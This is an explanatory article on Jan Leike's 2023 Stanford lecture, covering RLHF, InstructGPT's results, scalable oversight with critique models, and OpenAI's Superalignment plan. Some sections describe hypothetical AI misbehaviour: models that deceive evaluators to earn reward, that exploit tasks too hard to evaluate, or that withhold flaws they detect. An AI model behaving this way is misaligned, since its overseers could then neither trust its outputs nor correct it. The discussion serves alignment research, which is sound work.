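# Jan Leike's 2023 Stanford lecture "Language and Human Alignment"

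## The lecture's setting and its first half: InstructGPT and human feedback

*Language and Human Alignment* is a guest lecture that Jan Leike gave at Stanford University in early 2023, while he was leading the alignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Leike used "alignment" to mean building AI systems that follow human intent. In the first half of the lecture, he explained how OpenAI used people's comparisons of models' answers to train language models (programs that learn to predict text) to do what people ask. In the second half, he argued that this training will stop working on tasks too hard for people to judge, and proposed that AI systems should help with the judging.

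The lecture was part of CS25, a Stanford seminar on transformers, the neural network design behind most language models. Researchers from companies and universities present recent work there, and attendance is the only homework, according to Stanford's *CS25* page for 2026, the course's sixth run. Stanford's schedule for winter 2023 listed Leike for 17 January, a week after an introduction by Andrej Karpathy, but the dates were subject to change. The recording, Stanford's *Language and Human Alignment*, runs for 66 minutes and is dated 20 May 2023. This is probably the upload date, since the recordings of the neighboring talks are dated one day apart, while the talks were a week apart. Leike also told a student that ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, "hasn't been out that long", which is consistent with a January lecture, but only the schedule gives the exact day.

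Leike wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error toward a numerical reward) at the Australian National University in 2016. He then spent four years at the AI company DeepMind and moved to OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). The Superalignment team he later co-led did not yet exist when he spoke at Stanford.

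### Team Human

Leike opened by describing a game between Team Human and Team AI. Team AI's players join one at a time, and most so far had been weak or good only at something narrow, but stronger ones kept joining. Leike said ChatGPT could already recall more facts and use more languages than any person, and that it wrote about 50 words a second at roughly a hundredth of what a person would cost at minimum wage. In the long run, he expected Team Human's only advantage to be that it picks which AI players join.

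He drew two goals from this. The first was to recruit AI players to humanity's side, which he called alignment, and the second was to write the rules of the game so that Team Human does not lose. Leike then set the rules aside and focused on alignment, which was his own work. In this picture humanity chooses as one team, but in 2023 a handful of competing companies did most of the choosing.

Leike split human intent into the explicit instruction and a longer set of unstated expectations that are harder to write down. The system should do what the person meant even where the literal words differ, avoid making things up or causing harm, and ask when it is unsure. In an earlier essay, *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike had separated alignment from capability. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure then comes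 from a lack of capability, alignment, or both, but it can be hard to tell which. For example, when a customer service agent doesn't answer a question, an outsider can't tell whether the agent doesn't know the answer or has orders not to give it.

One of the essay's everyday examples of misalignment is the ad that viewers must sit through before a music video. A reader objected in the comments that such systems are well aligned, but with somebody else. This is a good objection, and it came up again at Stanford when students asked whose preferences go into the training.

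### From predicting text to following instructions

Modern language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet. Fine-tuning then shapes how it behaves, and is much shorter. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only been pretrained. Fortune (2022) reported an example from Leike in which GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It might well respond with more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the big bang. This is quite reasonable as a prediction of what comes next on a web page, but useless to someone who wants an explanation.

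The remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Leike had helped to develop at DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a scoring rule. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward that predicted their choices, and the agents trained to maximize it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, though it is unclear how one would write a reward for that movement by hand.

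Leike also described a weakness found in the experiments to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. When people stopped giving feedback partway through training, the robot drifted into movements unlike any the predictor had seen. The predictor kept scoring them with full confidence, and the robot learned odd behavior that nobody had wanted.

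*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Leike was one of the project's two team leads. The team hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, after a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and the labelers wrote others. More than 96% of the data was in English.

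Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, a step Leike skipped in the lecture for simplicity. Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

Next came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 further prompts a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. For each pair of answers in a ranking, training minimizes this loss:

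$$L(x,a,b) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $b$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the reward. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over each ranking's pairs so that a long ranking counts no more than a short one.

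Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 2 and another a 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a labeler would choose the first answer 73% of the time. The loss on that pair is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$ if the labeler chooses the first answer and about 1.31 if the labeler chooses the second. In the second case, training pulls the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Rewards of 102 and 101 would lead to the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

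In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model from the first step answers customers' prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human labels enter at this point. When a student asked why PPO, Leike replied that OpenAI had invented it, that it worked pretty well, and that his team had not carefully compared the alternatives. The quantity to maximize is:

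$$E_{(x,y)\sim\pi^{RL}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi^{RL}$, the model it started from is $\pi^{SFT}$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The first bracket contains the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.02. An answer that has become 100 times likelier than it was at the start then loses $0.02\times\log 100\approx 0.09$ points of reward, which is very little. An answer that has become $10^{50}$ times likelier, which is possible because any particular long text starts with a minute probability, loses 2.3 points. That is a lot on a scale where a lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons. The penalty addresses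 the same problem as in the backflip example. The reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones labelers ranked, and a model that drifts far enough from its start will produce nonsense that scores well.

The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text. The researchers added it after their first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this drop in performance an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would not adopt a method that made models less capable. They use the name InstructGPT for the version with the extra term, PPO-ptx. It reduced the drops on all the affected tests and beat GPT-3 on one of them, but it still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. The researchers also tried raising $\beta$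 instead of adding the new term, but that did not fix the problem.

### What the study found

When both models had the full 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to steer it toward following instructions.

Leike showed another result from the same study, which he said "really blew my mind". The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better with labelers than the full-size GPT-3. The claim holds up, and the ratio of sizes is closer to 135 than 100. Ouyang and colleagues scored every model by how often labelers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, and the small InstructGPT scored higher than the large GPT-3.

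There are two obvious reasons to doubt this result. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and the judges were the same labelers whose preferences the model had been trained on. The researchers checked both. The results did not change significantly on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. So the preference was real, at least among contractors of this kind judging everyday requests.

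Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no less when the prompt didn't. Bias did not improve. InstructGPT could also give silly answers, such as several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, called the models "quite far from fully aligned" and said that some customers found them less creative than the pretrained ones.

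Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and they now use AI models to make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Human comparisons are therefore one of several parts of training.

Leike's figures for training InstructGPT are also mostly accurate. He said the most compute-intensive version took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning, 60 for reinforcement learning and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at $10^{15}$ operations a second. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together therefore took 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

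Leike's "around 50,000 comparisons" must refer to the 51,094 prompts with rankings in the study's training and validation sets. But each ranking covered four to nine answers (Leike said three to six) and so contained 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The training set alone therefore holds roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. Leike presented the 20,000 hours of human feedback as his own calculation. The figure also appears in the OpenAI post, but he co-wrote that post, so it doesn't independently confirm the number. The figure is plausible, since it amounts to 500 hours for each of 40 labelers, or about three months of full-time work.

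### Why not just imitate people?

A student asked how this compared with simply training on human answers. In the study, the model trained only on human demonstrations did better than GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3's prompt included examples, but worse than the models that were further trained with reinforcement learning.

Leike saw two problems with imitation. The model has to copy things it cannot do when people are better at a task, and it has to adopt the worse human method when it is better than they are. With RLHF, the model can try any approach and keep what scores well. Leike also favored RLHF because people can often judge work they could not have produced themselves, and the second half of the lecture builds on this point.

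### Whose preferences

Leike said that labelers often disagree, but that this had not been a problem in practice because "the model will average over all of that". In the study, two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between two answers. A reward model trained on one group of labelers predicted another group's choices with 70% accuracy, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

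If 60% of labelers would choose one answer and 40% another, the averaged reward is slightly higher for the majority's answer, and a model trained to maximize reward will give that answer far more than 60% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues were more cautious about averaging than Leike was in the lecture. They wrote that the average may be the wrong target when a text particularly affects a minority group. They also admitted that, to save money, they had collected only one judgment for most comparisons, so nobody can see where labelers would have disagreed on those.

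Another student asked about people who might deliberately steer the feedback. Leike answered that OpenAI should not train on whatever users type in. It hired people to rate answers instead, which raises the question of whom it hires. He thought OpenAI was doing "quite poorly" at collecting a "diverse and representative set of human preferences" and was mostly taking whomever it could get. He wanted more research on this, some of it outside the big technology companies, because those companies have an incentive to gather preferences in ways that humanity might not endorse on reflection.

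The study supports his point. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Researchers and customers also influenced the model. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled the edge cases, and the prompts came from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Leike attributed ChatGPT's structured, technical style to the larger share of programmers among the people who produced its training data.

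### New abilities or old ones?

Leike said that the vast majority of a model's abilities come from pretraining and that fine-tuning unlocks them. People credit fine-tuning because they never saw these abilities in the pretrained model, which was "so misaligned" that it produced random web text instead of trying to help. GPT-3 illustrates the distinction in his essay, because it could do the task but did not.

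Some of the study's evidence supports him. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although its fine-tuning had included very little of either, and GPT-3 could do the same things with more careful prompting. The rate at which people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's also fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 got examples in its prompt, so prompting closed part of the gap without permanently changing the network. But Ouyang and colleagues did not measure the French and coding skills systematically. They showed a few examples with hand-picked prompts, which make unlocking plausible for those skills but don't establish it as a general rule.

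Leike applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT, which he described as an upgrade to InstructGPT that people could question and correct in conversation. Its biggest flaw was that it made up facts. It was also still sensitive to the wording of a prompt, which he counted as misalignment because an aligned model would do its best however the user phrased the request.

Leike said that if alignment work unlocks abilities, it will always look a little like work on making AI more capable. Another reason he called it "very dual-use" was that good alignment techniques can align a model with any values, including ones he and his colleagues would not endorse. InstructGPT had already demonstrated this on a small scale. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. They had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training and had left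 refusals for later work. In the lecture, Leike listed refusing harmful requests among ChatGPT's improvements.

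## The lecture's second half: using AI to help people judge AI

Leike based his case for human feedback on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". If people can judge work they couldn't produce, they can train a model to do a task better than they could themselves. He gave the examples of spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers who know which smartphone they like without knowing how to build one. He also said that listing what is wrong with a research paper is much easier than writing a good one.

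Leike also mentioned P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it can't. In sudoku, for example, a solver may have to try many numbers, but checking a finished grid is trivial, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

Leike knew that the principle has exceptions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes only that it holds for many of the tasks people care about. The paper names yes-or-no questions as an exception, but suggests that asking for an explanation along with the answer would usually make checking the easier task again. In a February 2023 workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike added cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

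### Two lines that cross

Leike then drew a diagram to explain why RLHF would stop working. The horizontal axis is AI progress and the vertical axis is task difficulty. The line for the hardest tasks that AI can do rises. The line for the hardest tasks that people can reliably evaluate is flat, because "humans don't get better with AI progress".

People can judge everything AI can do to the left of the point where the lines cross, but not everything it can do to the right. There, labelers still prefer one answer to another, and the reward model still learns to predict their choice, but the choice no longer tracks which answer is correct. Leike expected models trained this way to tell people what they want to hear instead of what the models "know to be true". The models might also learn to deceive people, because deception would earn higher scores.

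The diagram simplifies by putting all tasks on a single scale of difficulty. For some tasks, the lines had already crossed by 2023, since people could not find every bug in a large code base, as Leike pointed out. One student worried that the flat line might fall. The student had shown ChatGPT to a 10-year-old cousin and wondered whether children who grow up taking its answers as true would get worse at judging them. Leike agreed that people might rely too much on immature technology, but hoped that the cousin's generation would learn to use it well.

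RLHF can also fail on tasks that people judge easily, as with the simulated robot that learned odd movements once people stopped giving feedback. Leike and colleagues described the same failure in an Atari game, where the reward model's scores rose while the agent's real game score collapsed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) lists several such limits that Leike did not stress. Some of them would remain even with better evaluation. For example, a reward model can generalize badly from correct labels, and a single reward function can't represent a society whose members want different things.

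### Having AI find the flaw

Leike proposed using AI's growing capabilities to improve people's ability to evaluate AI. Suppose a language model writes an entire code base. Nobody can find all the bugs in it, and it could contain a Trojan, which is deliberately hidden malicious code. But a second model can search for bugs and point them out, so a person can check one reported flaw at a time instead of searching the whole code base. Once a person has seen a particular bug, it is fairly easy to confirm that the code doesn't do what it should.

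Such methods are called scalable oversight. The assistant might also check facts, find quotations or explain an answer. In the long run, Leike wanted AI to do all the intellectual work of evaluation so that people could concentrate on deciding what they want.

The idea goes back to recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. People first train an agent, $A_1$, on tasks they can judge unaided. They then use $A_1$ to help them judge a more capable agent, $A_2$, use $A_2$ to help them judge $A_3$, and so on. One example from the proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. Each assistant's job is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train them with ordinary feedback.

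Leike and colleagues compared this to a logical formula:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

In the coding example, $x$ is a code base and $y$ is a report of a possible bug. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean that the report fails to show a real bug in the code. The formula then means that there is a code base for which every possible bug report fails. One agent looks for such a code base, another looks for a report that succeeds, and the person only has to check individual reports. More levels of assistance add more alternations of "there is" and "for all".

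A bug report may itself be too hard to check. In the workshop talk, Leike discussed bugs that someone can demonstrate only with a complicated test, which may have bugs of its own. People would then need another assistant to evaluate the test. He called tasks that people can judge alone level one, tasks they can judge with an assistant trained on level one level two, and so on. It is hard to know which level a task is on. A model might recognize that a task is too hard for its current evaluators and take the chance to do whatever it wants. Leike said he didn't know how to solve this. The 2018 proposal also left open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes by the next.

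### The critique study

Scalable oversight is hard to test because the test task should be realistic and too hard for people to judge alone, but the experimenter has to know the right answer. One approach, called sandwiching, uses tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and checks whether non-experts with AI help reach the experts' verdict. Leike thought this was useful but limited to tasks for which trustworthy experts exist.

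He preferred to plant flaws, a method he called targeted perturbations. Someone takes a good answer and introduces a subtle but important error. Evaluators then see either the original or the damaged version, chosen at random, and some of them get help from AI. The experimenter knows which version is worse, so they can measure whether AI help makes people more likely to find the flaw.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Leike, used part of this method in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned language models to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to the video game Minecraft.

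In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of fairly long passages. Half of the time they also saw up to eight critiques written by the best model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. That same model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, either as well as they could or with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. The people who planted the flaws later checked whether the labelers had found them.

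| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per deliberately misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Leike told the students that people found 50% more flaws with help. This matches the study's main result of about 50% more critiques across all three kinds of summary. Not every critique was correct, but the number of valid ones on the misleading summaries rose by 55%, which supports his figure. The effect was slightly larger for the planted flaws. Labelers found 27% of them without help and 45% with it, an increase of two thirds, but they still missed more than half.

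The study followed only part of the procedure Leike described. Labelers listed flaws but did not have to decide whether they were looking at a sound or a damaged version. Planted flaws may also differ from those that models produce on their own. At the workshop, someone objected that an assistant might notice that a text had been altered without understanding what was wrong with it. Leike agreed that damaged answers should look natural and that this could be quite difficult to arrange.

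A student asked whether the critiques just made people complain about things they wouldn't otherwise have minded. Leike said the model was often nitpicking, but that the effect remained significant when labelers rated how severe the flaws were. The study supports his answer. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but labelers also found more major and critical ones, and the share of critiques that were valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it).

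Leike also conceded that many of the critiques were "actually quite garbage". He didn't think this mattered much, because people can read a bad critique and throw it away. But people can only do this if they can tell the critique is bad, and Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

In his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the 50% figure "a surprisingly strong result" because the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were. He took this as a reason to expect more from recursive reward modeling. His reasoning has some merit, since an easy task leaves little room for help to make a difference. Saunders and colleagues concluded more cautiously from the same fact that the result might not carry over to harder tasks, and the experiment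 can't settle the question.

It matters whether critiques improve as fast as the answers they check. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. The pattern was less clear on other tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was a fundamental trend. They had trained their models only with supervised fine-tuning, so they did not know what would happen if reinforcement learning were used to train one model to write convincing answers and another to find fault with them.

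### The discriminator-critique gap

An assistant is of little use if it can detect a flaw but doesn't point it out. Leike described a way to measure this problem, called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers fine-tune two models from the same pretrained model. One, the discriminator, only classifies answers as flawed or not, and the other writes critiques. The gap is the difference between how often the discriminator is right and how often a critique leads a person to the flaw.

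Suppose the discriminator recognizes 90 out of 100 flawed answers and the critiques lead people to the flaw in 70. The gap is 20 percentage points, so the model recognizes at least 20 flawed answers without successfully explaining what is wrong with them. Leike said a large gap would be "very worrying", because the model could detect many flaws that its critiques didn't help people find.

But raw percentages can mislead, because a discriminator that called every answer flawed would score 100 out of 100 in this example. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured how well each method chooses between two answers to the same question. The discriminator picks the answer it rates as less likely to be flawed. For the critiques, a person judges how serious the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious criticism is chosen. The researchers then compare the chosen answer with an ordinary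 one from the same model. If the discriminator's choices win 62% of these comparisons and the critiques' choices win 58%, the gap is 4 points. The highest possible score is 75%, because half the time the model's ordinary answer is already the better of the two, which counts as a tie.

The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same as models got larger. It was also positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model has to make a logical formula true. But it was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading comprehension test, so critiques did better than the discriminator on those tasks. One possible reason is that a critique can be a guess. The model can point to a digit it is unsure about, and the checker (a program on these tasks) confirms whether it is wrong.

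Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. This could happen without any concealment. For example, a discriminator might mark a summary down because it recognizes the style of a labeler who often makes mistakes, without identifying any particular flaw.

A small gap is not very reassuring either. If the discriminator and the critiques both catch 70% of flaws, the gap may be zero, but each still misses 30%. On summaries, the discriminator also learned from human judgments, so neither model was trained directly on flaws that people consistently overlook, which are the ones that matter most to the right of the crossing point.

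### Is checking really easier?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed Leike's premise in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He pointed out that NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The P versus NP example therefore shows only that, among problems that are easy to check, checking is easier than solving.

He gave a counterexample from computing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. A commenter replied that an evaluator doesn't need a general method. If someone asks for a program that stops and gets one they can't understand, they can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth's side answered that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems simple but isn't.

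The two sides were partly talking about different tasks. Leike's coding example depends on the fact that people can usually confirm a particular bug easily once someone has pointed it out, but confirming that no bugs remain is much harder. In the formula above, a person can check any single report $y$, but to approve the code they must be confident about every possible $y$. Another commenter noted that someone who finds and fixes bugs one after another still doesn't know when to stop.

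This is a serious limit on Leike's principle, but it doesn't refute his proposal, because training can improve a model even if evaluators catch only some of its mistakes. The limit matters most when one undetected flaw could do great damage, since evaluators then need to be nearly certain they haven't missed one. Wentworth later argued in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that much of the disagreement about whether people can delegate work to AI comes from differing views on how easy verification is.

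### Sudden jumps, hidden goals and interpretability

Another student asked what would happen if AI's abilities jumped suddenly. Leike said a model 1,000 times larger than the last one would be quite difficult to evaluate if it arrived overnight, so developers should scale up in smaller steps. But he also expected the assistant to come from the same pretrained model as the system it checks, so the two would improve together. Researchers could then use the discriminator-critique gap to check whether the assistant was reporting what it could detect.

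Another worry is inner misalignment, in which a model learns goals that differ from the ones its training rewards. Leike described a model that learns internal procedures with their own goals, which do what people want on familiar inputs but something else when the inputs change. The model might even cause that change itself. Leike argued that if people have a training signal they trust, they can keep training the model on the new inputs until it behaves well there too. He thought getting that signal right, known as outer alignment, would be about 90% of the effort, and that much of the rest might follow from it.

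This works only if people notice the bad behavior and can correct it before it does irreparable harm. Casper and colleagues considered it a fundamental limit of RLHF that a model can behave badly in use even if every reward during training was correct. Leike said it was unclear how often such failures would happen in practice and that researchers would have to test this.

Leike called interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, another useful tool for detecting deception, but he suspected that it was "not sufficient" for alignment and "might not be necessary". If developers throw out every model in which their tools detect misalignment, they may end up selecting models whose misalignment the tools can't detect. He also wondered whether what a model thinks would still matter if people could be confident that everything it does is what they want.

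A commenter on the link post for Leike's December essay, *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, had already objected that judging behavior, though usually easier than producing it, becomes much harder if a model with bad motives chooses its behavior to fool the evaluator. Leike accepted that motives matter but was still optimistic about testing both the reward model and the behavior, including with deliberately difficult cases.

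### Automating alignment research

The goal in Leike's December essay was to align a system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. This was more modest than solving every alignment problem, which he did not expect his own team to do. A student asked what would happen if progress required conceptual breakthroughs that even experts would struggle to verify. Leike replied that he found alignment research much easier to evaluate than to produce. If people couldn't recognize a brilliant idea unaided, he said, AI could help them find its strengths and weaknesses and suggest experiments to test it. He agreed that RLHF alone might produce a proposal that looks good but leads to misaligned AI.

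Leike had discussed this objection in 2022 in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One commenter imagined, with invented numbers, $2^{200}$ short texts that look like promising alignment proposals, of which only $2^{100}$ are correct. A system that picks a promising text at random would then be right once in $2^{100}$ tries. Another commenter objected that the same argument would count against human researchers, who don't pick their ideas at random either. The first commenter's point was that people have some tendency toward truth besides wanting to look convincing, and that training an AI for approval doesn't give it that tendency.

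In that discussion, Leike distinguished two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people can reliably reject every bad proposal by themselves, in which case RLHF might be enough. He thought this was probably false. The weaker version is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he was fairly optimistic about this. He also argued that if good proposals weren't easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in "pretty big trouble" as well, because they couldn't convince anyone that their ideas were good. A critic replied that the more likely danger was that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws.

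Leike was least confident about philosophy. Replying to a question under the December essay, he said he wasn't sure that evaluating philosophy is always easier than producing it, and that a charismatic manifesto written by AI could be very persuasive and very hard to refute. He hoped that preventing the most serious risks would require solving few new philosophical problems. The questioner replied with a long list of such problems, including when an AI should defer to its user on ethical questions and how it should help people whose own values are confused.

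## Superalignment and Leike's departure from OpenAI, July 2023 to May 2024

Six months after the lecture, OpenAI made automating alignment research a company program. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), posted on 5 July, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that they would co-lead a new team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade.

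The team would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align stronger systems step by step. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that a solution would need enough evidence to convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

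Most of Leike's old alignment team joined the Superalignment team, according to a tweet of his in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The old team had worked both on aligning current models and on problems that did not exist yet. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT's success, the work on current models had spread to other teams with probably more than a hundred people. Superalignment took over the research on future problems.

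### What had changed since the lecture

Leike explained the plan that summer in long interviews with Filan and Rob Wiblin. Much of the plan came from the lecture. He still argued that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, and still wanted critique models, planted flaws and measurements of the discriminator-critique gap. But he now emphasized generalization, automated interpretability and tests on deliberately misaligned models much more.

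Research on generalization studies what a model will do on tasks where people can't give reliable feedback. Leike's example was a model whose evaluators penalize every bug they find in its code. The model might learn to avoid all bugs, or only the ones people would find. Both lessons fit the training data equally well, so developers can't tell from the data which one the model has learned.

Leike still thought interpretability might prove unnecessary, but he told Filan it would be crazy not to try it, because researchers can measure every neuron in an artificial network exactly. His team had already asked GPT-4 to explain what each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responded to. One neuron, for example, responded to text about Canada. The team scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it alone to predict the neuron's activity on new text. Most of the explanations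 were poor, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Leike liked the method anyway because it could cover a whole network without people inspecting each part.

The team also planned to train models to deceive people and check whether its other methods caught them. The models' hidden goal would be harmless, such as running Python code that does nothing. Filan worried that critique models might learn to write critiques that merely sound good, which would repeat the problem with RLHF at the level of critiques. Leike agreed that this could happen and wanted to use the same test to measure how often a deliberately deceptive model got past the evaluators.

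Leike wanted to keep some methods, such as interpretability, out of training and use them only to check the result. He told Wiblin that training against such tools would probably make them useless.

### Could an AI do the research?

Leike expected others to make models better at research, and saw his team's job as making such a model trustworthy enough to use. The model would take over one kind of task after another, such as running an experiment or suggesting what to try next. If AI did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, he said, researchers could get 100 or 1,000 times as much done. His estimate leaves out the time people would need to check the AI's work, even though the plan starts from the difficulty of checking it.

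Filan asked whether a system creative enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, in which case people would have to solve the hard part before it could help. Leike thought only experiments could settle this. He argued that an AI could be very useful on small, well-defined tasks without pursuing any long-term goal, and that people only had to align the next generation of models, which could then help align the one after. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment of resources but didn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

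In mid-2023 nobody could test this. Leike's team had tried GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to help much. Leike wanted to know within two years which alignment techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three, by mid-2026.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In December 2023, the team published its main result on generalization in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People who supervise a superhuman model will be weaker than the model. No such model was available for experiments, so the team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

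They first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do the task. These steps give three scores, and the result is the share of the gap between weak and strong that the student closes, called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

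$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels. The PGR is then $(75-60)/(90-60)=50\%$. If the large model trained on the small model's labels did no better than the small model, the PGR would be zero.

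The student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so it isn't obvious that it should do better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to show it which task the researchers mean. This is close to Leike's view that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities from pretraining.

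The students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size |
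| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers added about 10 to 20 points |

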